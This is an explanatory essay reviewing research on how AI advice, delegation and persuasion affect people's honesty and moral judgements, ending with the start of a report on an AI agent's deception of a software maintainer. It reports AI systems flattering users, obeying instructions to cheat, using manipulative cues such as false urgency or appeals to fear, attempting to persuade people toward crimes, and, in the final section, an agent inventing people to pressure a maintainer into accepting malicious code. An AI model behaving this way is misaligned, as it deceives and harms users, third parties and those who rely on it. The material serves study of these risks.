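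Some influences change a person's mind about what is true or right, while others give an excuse to someone who already wants to do the thing. The direction in which people move is one clue to which kind of influence it was, because a good argument can persuade someone to give up money as well as take it, but an excuse only helps people do what already tempted them.

### How dice reveal lying

Much of the evidence comes from a simple game. A researcher asks people to roll a die in private, then pays them according to the number they report. The researcher can't tell whether any particular person lied, but knows that honest reports from a large group would average about 3.5, and that about one in six would be a six.

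In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) ran this game online with 1,817 people. A one was worth 50p and a six £3, though only a randomly chosen tenth of participants were paid. One group got no advice. The others first read a short text, written by a person or an AI, that encouraged either honesty or lying. The table shows the results for people who knew only that the author was equally likely to be a person or an AI.

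| Advice | Average report | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Be honest, written by AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Be honest, written by a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Lie, written by AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Lie, written by a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| Expected if everyone were honest | 3.50 | 16.7% |

The number of reported sixes gives a rough estimate of how many people lied to claim the highest roll. At the rate in the table, 324 of every 1,000 people who read the AI's advice to lie would report a six. Only about 167 would have rolled one, so the other 157 lied. That is about 19% of the 833 people who rolled a lower number. The same calculation gives about 5% for people who read no advice.

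This count leaves out smaller lies, such as reporting a two as a four, which also raise the average. People who read no advice reported few extra sixes, but their average was almost half a point too high, so most of that excess must have come from smaller lies.

### Advice as an excuse

The AI's advice to lie raised the average report by about 0.6 points. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, even though people lied without advice and so had room to improve.

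Telling people who wrote the advice made no difference either. People who knew that an AI had written their advice to lie reported an average of 4.61, almost the same as those who didn't know. Without a label, people correctly guessed whether the author was an AI only half the time. This result suggests that making AI systems identify themselves, as governments often propose, does little to protect people from bad advice.

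The advice to lie seems to have worked mainly as an excuse. Everyone had read the payment rules, so they already knew that a six paid most. If people had been weighing arguments, the case for honesty should have swayed at least some of them. Afterwards, among people who knew who had written their advice, those advised to lie rated lying as more justifiable than those advised to be honest (41 against 28 on a scale of 0 to 100). They also thought it was more common. Leib and colleagues note that people gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have adjusted their views to fit what they had done.

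Participants also divided responsibility for their report on a scale from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). The average was 28 with an AI adviser and 27 with a human one, so people mostly held themselves responsible, much as Milgram's participants did when he asked them. If the advice gave them an excuse, it doesn't seem to have been "the AI told me to" and may have been "everyone does it".

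Another, simpler explanation is that participants thought the researchers didn't mind if they lied. The researchers introduced each text with the words "To help you with your decision", so a participant who then read encouragement to lie could reasonably draw that conclusion. This would be a demand characteristic of the kind Orne described. It would also explain why it didn't matter who wrote the text, since the same researchers had passed on every one.

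Nobody asked the participants beforehand whether they thought such a lie was wrong, so the experiment can't show how many broke a stated limit. But even participants who had read advice to lie rated the appropriateness of over-reporting at only 34 out of 100 on average, so some of the liars probably disapproved of what they were doing.

### Tests with newer models

The AI in this experiment was GPT-J, an early open-source language model that Leib and colleagues trained on advice written by people. Human coders then removed unclear texts. Participants read one short text and couldn't reply to it. A current model can hold a conversation and answer objections, so it might have a larger effect.

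There is little evidence on whether advice from newer AI models also increases lying. *Replication Report* confirms the original results, but it reanalyses the same data instead of running the experiment with a newer model. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants were paired and earned money only if both reported the same number. AI advice increased lying there too, according to VentureBeat's *AI can persuade people to make ethically questionable decisions, study finds*.

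*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, which used a current model and tested charitable giving rather than lying. Some of the 572 participants served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people decided to give.

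This doesn't contradict the dice result. Keeping lottery money isn't dishonest, so most people wouldn't need an excuse to do it. The people who received advice had also stated a preference before the conversation, and may have wanted to stick to it. The experiment suggests that talking to a capable model isn't enough by itself to change how people spend real money. It can't show whether the same model would increase lying if it encouraged people to lie.

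### Chatbots that take the user's side

People often ask chatbots about their own quarrels, and the answers tend to flatter them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that their answers endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human answers did. An earlier version of the paper included posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all 2,000 posters to be at fault, but the models' answers cleared an average of 51% of them.

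The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read either a flattering AI answer or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Fortune (2026) reports that these participants then wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict.

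Cheng and colleagues give these results in the earlier version, on seven-point scales.

| Effect of flattering answers, compared with answers that didn't flatter | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effect was much smaller for real conflicts, where people had their own memories to rely on and already cared about the outcome, but it is still notable for a single conversation of eight exchanges. The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect.

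These people seem to have been partly persuaded, because they changed their view of whether they had done wrong. Someone who firmly believes in apologising to people they have hurt can still fail to see that this standard applies, and so not apologise, because a chatbot has assured them that they hurt nobody. But most people in a quarrel would like to hear that they were right, so the answers may also have given them an excuse.

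The comparison doesn't show whether flattery made people more stubborn, criticism made them more willing to apologise, or both. In the imagined conflicts, the other group read an answer saying that they were at fault, and neither experiment in the earlier version had a group that received no answer. If criticism had some effect, the AI was moving people towards a view they didn't want to accept, which an excuse can't do.

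Users know that models flatter them, Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford (2026), but knowing this doesn't seem to help much. According to The Decoder, telling participants that the answer came from an AI made no difference, nor did giving it a neutral, machine-like tone. People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings therefore has a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

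### Orders from an AI supervisor

Unlike an adviser, a supervisor has power over a person's pay and promotion. Leadership researchers ran four experiments, with 1,701 people in total, to test whether people would follow an unfair instruction from an AI supervisor as readily as from a human one.

In one study, participants imagined working in the personnel department of a company that needed to cut salaries. They had to recommend a cut of up to $5,000 for an assistant who was the single parent of a two-year-old. After they named a figure, their supervisor told them that single parents miss more work and that the cut should be $4,151. The supervisor was either a senior colleague called Alex Davie or an AI program called CompNet. Participants then made a final recommendation.

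On average, people moved 31% of the way from their first figure to the supervisor's when the supervisor was human, and 24% when it was an AI. At those rates, someone who first suggested $1,000 would settle on a final cut of about $1,977 under the human supervisor and $1,756 under the AI.

The last experiment replaced the imaginary salary with what participants believed was another person's real bonus, though nobody actually lost any money. Participants predicted how well a partner, supposedly an unemployed single parent, would do in a test of concentration, and recommended a matching bonus of up to a dollar. A human or AI supervisor said that single parents of young children are often tired, and told them to give 8 cents. Participants moved 40% of the way toward that figure for a human supervisor and 29% for an AI.

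The researchers suspected that people resist an AI because they think it can't feel or plan as a person does. Two experiments tested this, with mixed results. In one, they gave the AI a human name and voice and said it could experience emotions. Participants credited it with more of a mind, but followed it no more than they followed an ordinary AI. In the other, they described a human supervisor as lacking empathy and foresight, and people followed him about as little as they followed the AI. Perhaps participants didn't believe the AI had emotions, or perhaps people dislike taking orders about a struggling parent from someone they have just heard is unfeeling.

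Few participants can have wanted to cut a single parent's pay, so the desire for an excuse explains little here. The supervisor applied pressure but also gave a reason, so some people may have yielded to the pressure while others may have believed that the parent would perform badly. In the experiment that paid a bonus for accurate predictions, lowering the figure could have been an honest, if prejudiced, guess.

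### A rule that costs only the person who follows it

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) found no difference between an AI and a human in that role. They showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, which disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time and keep 10 cents for each coin left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so following it cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it didn't hurt anyone.

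Participants followed the rule at about the same rate whether they were told that ChatGPT (64.3%) or another participant (63.9%) had chosen it. The sample was large enough that a true difference of more than about seven percentage points is unlikely. People felt less close to ChatGPT than to other participants, but that didn't make them less likely to follow its rule. Those who expected others to follow the rule were more likely to follow it themselves.

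This result need not conflict with the salary experiments, because the two tasks asked people for different things. Waiting for a sign to change requires no trust in whoever chose the rule. In the same group's earlier work, people followed rules at similar rates whether the rules came from the experimenter, a stranger, a political ally or an opponent. If the source of a rule hardly matters in this game, it is unlikely to show a difference between rules from humans and rules from AI.

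Someone who gives in to a supervisor's instruction to cut a parent's pay has to trust that the supervisor understands the situation or has the right to decide. People may doubt both more when the supervisor is a program, especially when someone else will suffer for a mistake.

But harm to another person can't be the whole explanation. In the Polish version of Milgram's experiment, people obeyed a humanoid robot about as much as a professor, perhaps because the university backed both. The salary experiments also used an invented program, whereas Suri and colleagues named one that many people use. A version of the coin game in which obeying the rule took money from somebody else would help distinguish between these explanations.

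Following the rule cost people money, so it can't have been an excuse to do what they wanted, and no one had given them a reason to follow it. Many people seem to follow a rule simply because it is a rule or because they think others follow it, and an AI can use that habit as easily as a person can.

### Handing the task to a machine

People can also avoid doing wrong directly by getting someone else to do it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people delegate to a machine. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, starting with another dice game.

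In the first study, 597 people each saw ten die rolls and could earn a cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always claimed a six earned 60. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, so this time the researchers could identify individual liars.

The researchers randomly assigned people to report the die rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows one, report six". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The rest turned a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

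| How people made their reports | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

In a second study, 596 people could choose whether to use the program. About half of them did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the table.

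The first study assigned people to groups at random, so about 95% of those who used the dial would presumably have been honest if they had reported the rolls themselves. Only about 15% chose the honest setting. At least 80% of the people who used the dial therefore seem to have asked a machine to do something dishonest that they would not have done themselves.

### Why a vague goal makes cheating easier

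Köbis and colleagues explain this in terms of moral cost, the discomfort of seeing yourself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. People cheat when the gain seems worth that discomfort. Writing "if the die shows one, report six" spells out a lie, so it should feel about as uncomfortable as lying yourself. But someone who turns a dial towards profit hasn't mentioned lying. The program then makes false reports to increase profit, and the person can say they never asked for any. The money is the same but the discomfort is less, so more people are willing to cheat.

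The dial gave people an excuse to cheat, although nobody encouraged them to or argued that it was acceptable. "Maximize profit" was also a euphemism in this game, since false reports were the only way to earn more. Some people may therefore not have noticed that they were asking for a lie, as the theory of ethical fading would predict.

The moral-cost account doesn't explain every result. A quarter of the people who wrote rules were dishonest even though they had to spell out the lie, which the researchers hadn't expected. Having a machine make the report may give people some distance from the lie even when their instructions are explicit.

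The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time. Others may have chosen the middle as a sensible compromise without thinking hard about what it meant. But random choices can't explain how many people chose the far end. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, indicates that at least a third of those who cheated with the dial asked for the maximum, compared with the sixth expected from random settings. The results were similar when the researchers changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

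Some of the 95% who were honest when they reported the rolls themselves may not have acted from conviction. They knew the rolls had appeared on the researchers' screen, and Köbis and colleagues say this version of the game tends to make people more honest. In the advice experiment, where people rolled in private, many lied without any encouragement. So the dial may have spared some people the embarrassment of an obvious lie and made others feel less guilty.

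The institute's summary describes companies that may have benefited from vague goals in the same way. A ride-sharing company's pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move around to create an artificial shortage, which raised fares. The company had probably given the program only the goal of increasing profit. A manager who sets such a goal without asking how the program meets it is in much the same position as someone using the dial.

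Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. A selfish instruction in that game can hurt the person who gives it as well as everyone else, whereas cheating in the dice experiments brought only a gain.

### Human and machine agents

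People usually instruct AI systems in ordinary language, as they would a colleague. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for reporting die rolls, once for a human and once for an AI model. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as when people wrote rules. The researchers found no clear evidence that participants asked for more cheating from the AI than from the human.

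A similar study used a tax game in which people reported their earnings and the tax went to the Red Cross. This time people wanted a human to declare slightly more of their income than an AI, 85.0% on average compared with 82.9%. How vague the instruction is therefore seems to matter much more than whether it goes to a human or a machine.

The larger difference was in compliance. The researchers gave the instructions to other participants, who could earn a bonus by following them, and to GPT-4. Both followed nearly all the honest instructions. The table shows how often each obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible.

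| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

A person who is delegated a dishonest task may well refuse, and a refusal like this ended the hoax call in Mount Washington. A machine that does as it is told removes that obstacle. Even if people ask machines to cheat no more often than they ask one another, more of the requested cheating will happen.

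These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would obey. But newer models weren't always easier to restrain. In the die-roll task, the researchers tried three warnings, placed either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. Each one made GPT-4 mostly honest. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating, even after a general reminder about fairness and integrity, unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls.

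A ban like that has to be specific to the task, so each kind of work needs a new one. A user who hopes the machine will cheat is unlikely to add it, so the employer or the developer must. Köbis and colleagues also suggest that people should always have the option of not delegating. In both the dice and the tax studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

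## AI systems told to persuade or manipulate

In large experiments, researchers have told AI models to change people's minds, and the models have usually been more persuasive than written text. Instructions to use guilt, fear and similar tactics made one model manipulate far more often, but seldom made it more successful. These experiments measured opinions, moral judgements and small payments. None of the participants were asked to break an ethical limit they had stated, so the results don't show how often an AI could persuade someone to do that.

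### A hidden goal and eight tactics

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on the company's model Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, personal finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of hearing one side of a question, and participants rated their view before and after.

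One group read cards that argued for one side. A second group talked with the AI for at least five exchanges. The researchers had given the model a covert goal, such as turning the person against a policy, but told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The third group talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with "manipulative cues", of which there were eight.

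| Cue | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes people feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or invents one |
| Othering and maligning | Divides people into "us" and "them" and unfairly blames "them" |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines trust in the people and institutions someone relies on |
| Doubt in one's perception | Makes people distrust their own memory or judgement |
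| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses people to fit in with a group |
| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a deadline or a shortage |

People in the second group thought they were learning about a topic, but the AI was steering them towards an answer it had been given in advance. Such hidden influence comes close to what Susser and colleagues call manipulation, even if every sentence is true.

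In the finance experiments, people believed they were testing an investment platform and divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements. Everyone then made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. Those who had discussed a policy could sign a petition and give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. The others could ask to see an adviser, and could also invest an extra dollar in the finance experiments or trade part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement in the health experiments. The researchers had made up the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and told participants so at the end.

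### What the AI changed

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The counts here are for people in the finance experiments who initially preferred the fund that the AI or the cards argued against. Of those who talked to an AI given manipulative instructions, 327 of 502 (65%) switched funds, compared with 153 of 435 (35%) of those who read the cards.

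The odds of switching are the number who switched divided by the number who didn't. With the AI, the odds were 327 ÷ 175, or 1.869. With the cards, they were 153 ÷ 282, or 0.543. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The shares who switched were 65% with the AI and 35% with the cards, so people were a little less than twice as likely to switch with the AI, not 3.44 times as likely.

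Shares calculated from the paper's raw counts are easier to compare. The rows on changing sides include only people who began on the opposite side.

| | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
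| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had the most influence over investments and the least over health. In the policy experiments, it changed more minds and gained more signatures than the cards did, but the difference in donations could be due to chance.

In the health experiments, the AI with only a covert goal was no better than the cards at changing people's preferences, and worse at strengthening preferences they already had. Participants found the AI repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

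The payments are weaker evidence of influence than they look. People invested their bonus in whatever mix of funds they had settled on, so someone who had rejected the AI's advice could still invest. A long conversation about funds may by itself have made people more confident about investing. Investing wasn't clearly a bad decision either, since they could gain a dollar but lose only 50 cents.

Indian participants were more likely than those from the other countries to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their existing views. Changes in opinion therefore don't reliably predict what people will do, even when researchers ask them to act a few minutes later.

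### More manipulation without more success

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to check every response in the policy experiments for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had only the covert goal. The goal itself probably prompted some of these cues. In conversations with simulated users, 22.3% of responses contained a cue when the model had a covert goal, compared with 1.9% when its instructions were to help the user decide.

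The explicit instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulation in the policy experiments, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could be due to chance. The instructions did help the AI change people's preferred supplement, and in finance, the share of people whose existing preference grew much stronger rose from 42% to 49%. But the researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the cues caused those gains.

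People were less likely to change their view in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned a group or cast doubt on their sources of information. No cue was reliably linked to what people did afterwards. These patterns don't prove that fear and guilt backfire, because the model may have used them mainly when someone was already resisting. To find out, researchers would have to assign each cue at random rather than let the model select when to use it.

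The counts are approximate. The checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human judges only 57% of the time on harder ones. Such errors could shift both figures, but they are unlikely to explain the wide gap between 8.8% and 30.3%.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which tested several leading models, also found that the situation matters a great deal and that the models had no stable tendency to manipulate. When a task gave them an opening to misrepresent what they would do later, they deceived more if deception benefited them and the user tolerated it. When the opening was to distort facts, the difficulty of the distortion mattered most. A model that behaves well when selling insurance may therefore behave badly in a negotiation.

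These results cast doubt on blocking manipulative language as a way to protect people. A filter that removed all appeals to guilt and false deadlines would have left most of the AI's influence over policy opinions intact.

### Facts, true and false

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Much of that influence seems to come from information. For two of the models, conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, one of those two models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

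When the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved people by 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Telling them to appeal to the listener's own moral values was less effective than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, much less than personalisation helped in the phishing trials. But a phishing email has to look relevant before anyone opens it, whereas these participants had already agreed to talk.

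Telling the models to use facts also made them less accurate. When told to do so, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the trials, suggests that a model trying to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones.

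Someone who changes their mind after hearing 25 claims, nine or ten of them wrong, may have reasoned well from bad information without anyone intending to deceive them. This makes the case hard to fit into the usual accounts of manipulation, but the person is no better informed than the victim of a deliberate lie.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI did better than expert persuaders on social and political issues. The experts included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. All the conversations were in writing, where an AI can produce facts almost instantly and a debater can't use voice or presence.

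### Talking through twenty dilemmas

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on moral judgments, which are closer to a person's ethical limits than opinions on tax or transport. The experiment used two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two, and after each discussion judged whether the act described was appropriate.

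People can reject a harmful act for different reasons, which a count of rejections can't distinguish. Someone who says it is wrong to torture a man to find a bomb may feel strongly about torture, or may care little about the people the bomb would kill. To separate the two, Lyu and colleagues used a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. In half of the dilemmas, the harmful act breaks a moral rule but does enough good that its consequences favor it. In the other half, a similar act achieves much less, for example because the bomb contains only paint, so both rules and consequences count against it.

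The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability U. When they don't, they follow the rule against harm with probability D. This gives two equations:

- Share of acts rejected when both principles say no = U + (1 − U) × D
- Share of acts rejected when the principles conflict = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U. Dividing the second by 1 − U then gives D.

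Suppose a woman rejects nine of the ten acts that both principles condemn and six of the ten on which they conflict. U is 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.3, and D is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If after a conversation she still rejects nine of the first kind but only three of the second, U doubles to 0.6, while D falls only to 0.75. She now weighs consequences much more heavily but has given up little of her commitment to the rule.

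In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with an AI a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The two groups' scores were almost identical at first, but afterwards each group scored higher than the other on the principle its AI had used. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person.

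| Gap between the two groups | During the session with the AI | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Following rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Weighing consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

A gap of 0.90 means the average person who talked to the rule-based AI scored higher on rule-following than about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later, the figure was about 70%. These are large effects for one session, but with about 60 people in each group, their exact sizes are uncertain. The researchers recruited 160 people, and 34 didn't complete all three rounds.

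Lyu and colleagues think the lasting change shows that people had absorbed the principles and weren't just going along with the AI. It might also show that participants remembered their answers. They judged the same 20 dilemmas all three times, and someone who had spent several minutes deciding that an act was acceptable could easily recall that two weeks later. New dilemmas in the last round would have tested whether people had learned a principle or just a verdict on each dilemma.

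A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that didn't talk to an AI. Compared with that group, each AI again moved people towards its own principle, by 0.77 and 0.67 standard deviations. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies. The analysis suggests people who became more rule-minded were less willing to vote for any of them, typically by a quarter to half a point on a seven-point scale. The policies included abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists, and few voters would oppose all three. Lyu and colleagues think rule-minded people are reluctant to endorse a change that might violate some moral value. But their figures estimate only the part of the effect that worked through rule-following, and this kind of analysis can't prove that becoming more rule-minded made people less willing to vote for the policies.

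Of these trials, only this one recorded people's moral judgements before the AI tried to influence them. If someone first called an act wrong and later called it acceptable, we could say that the AI had helped change their mind. But participants were judging an invented case and never had to act, and Bostyn's shock experiment suggests that such answers are only a modest guide to behaviour.

### Whether a model will try

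Researchers can test whether an AI would try to talk people into terrorism or kidnapping, but they can't ethically test whether it would succeed with real people. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has developed a test in which one AI model is told to persuade, a second plays the user, and a third judges whether the first tried to. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes 600 topics, ranging from the merits of cake and pie to abducting people for ransom.

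*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), the paper on the test, examines whether a model will blindly "follow orders", as Milgram did with people. In August 2025, many models would. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade users on about 30% of the plainly harmful topics. Leading models almost always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade somebody else to commit one. Developers had apparently trained them to refuse to help with crimes without giving much thought to requests for persuasion.

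The latest results, from February 2026, are mixed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade users on the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro, the model in the DeepMind study, tried about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. The standard prompt said that the conversation was for research and urged the model to persuade as though its life depended on it, but Gemini still tried 75% of the time without those two sentences.

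Newer models have since superseded all three, so these figures may not describe what people use now. But they show that a developer can nearly eliminate this behaviour and that it can return in a newer model. Google's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried to persuade on only 35% of the same topics.

In the sample conversations that Kowal and colleagues published, the simulated user first says that the act is wrong and explains why. Gemini praises the user's values, then presents the act as a way to live up to them. Bandura would have called this moral justification. It is a direct attempt to argue someone past a stated ethical limit, but the simulated user is a program, and its reaction is weak evidence of how a person would respond. Real people might well find such arguments repellent. FAR.AI replies that for crimes this serious, even a tiny success rate would matter.

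### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI manipulation outright. A practice is illegal under its first prohibition only if it meets all of several elements. Suppose a violent man has an AI system phone the bank clerk, pretend to be her bank's fraud department, and get her to read out his former partner's new address.

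| What Article 5 requires | In the clerk's case |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | The man uses one to make the call |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | It gives a false identity and invents an emergency |
| The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | The clerk doesn't know who wants the address, or why |
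| The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | She would have refused a stranger |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The man may attack his former partner |

Article 5 covers significant harm to the person whom the AI manipulates or to "another person or group of persons". The second part matters for overrides because people's ethical limits mostly protect others. The clerk loses nothing by reading out the address, so a law that covered only harm to her would miss the worst consequence of the call.

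A second prohibition covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability because of age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or another. But the system doesn't have to use a manipulative or deceptive technique, so the prohibition could cover one that tells the truth while pressing a costly loan on people it has identified as desperate. Companies that break either prohibition face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

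The requirement of significant harm leaves out a lot of manipulation. An AI that tricks someone into buying a slightly worse supplement has probably not broken the law. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should look for manipulation whether or not it leads to harm, partly because they can observe what a model says before its release but can only guess at what will happen later.

False claims are another difficulty. If a campaign told a model to use plenty of evidence, as the researchers did in the British trials, a third of the model's claims might be wrong, and voters could be badly misled. But a court would have to decide whether careless inaccuracy counts as a purposefully deceptive technique, and whether a changed vote amounts to significant harm.

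### Developers' own thresholds

Some AI companies have also set rules for themselves, aimed at much larger harms. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to the point where additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

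The call to the clerk could break European law, but it would fall far below this threshold because it harms only one person. The definition also sets no numerical cutoff. In the finance experiments, the AI nearly doubled the share of people who switched funds, but the thousand dollars were imaginary and the bonus was only a dollar. The threshold depends on whether the same model could do this with someone's pension, which no ethical experiment can test directly.

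If a model reached the threshold, Google DeepMind could still release it after writing a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable, and getting it approved internally. The company may consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. That is sensible for any one company, but if they all reason this way, they can all justify safeguards as weak as those of the least careful company.

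The usefulness of a threshold also depends on the tests behind it. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was better at it. They point out that the odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test had too few participants to rule out chance, so it couldn't show that the model had become more persuasive, and it gave little reassurance that it hadn't.

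xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside hacking and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI tracked persuasion in a similar way until April 2025, when it removed the category from its Preparedness Framework and left the problem to other policies, including limits on using its products for political campaigning.

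## An AI agent's attempt to deceive a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent invented several people and used them to try to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. The programmer refused. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the agent's hacking skills at the time but had not told it to deceive anyone, unlike researchers who have instructed models to manipulate people. A few years earlier, an attacker had used a much slower version of the same method on a different software project and got much further.

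### What a maintainer has to refuse

Anyone may read, copy and propose changes to open-source software, but a maintainer decides which changes become part of the program. Banks, hospitals and governments run a lot of this software and seldom read the code before installing a new version, so they depend on the maintainer to accept only changes that have been properly checked.

Some projects have a written rule that maintainers must read code before approving it. Many maintainers never state this duty, though most would presumably agree that it is wrong to approve a stranger's code unread. The duty is hard to keep because many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, a long change can take hours to check, and harmful code can look innocent even to an expert. So maintainers also reasonably consider who sent the change, how good that person's earlier work was, and whether anyone else has reviewed it,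 but an attacker can fake all of these.

### XZ Utils

Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it more or less alone for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes.

In the spring of 2022, people using other names complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow. One wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Another person sympathized about his health but told him the community wanted more. Collin was already thinking of giving Jia Tan a bigger role, and over the following months he did. By the spring of 2023, Jia Tan was approving changes and publishing new versions.

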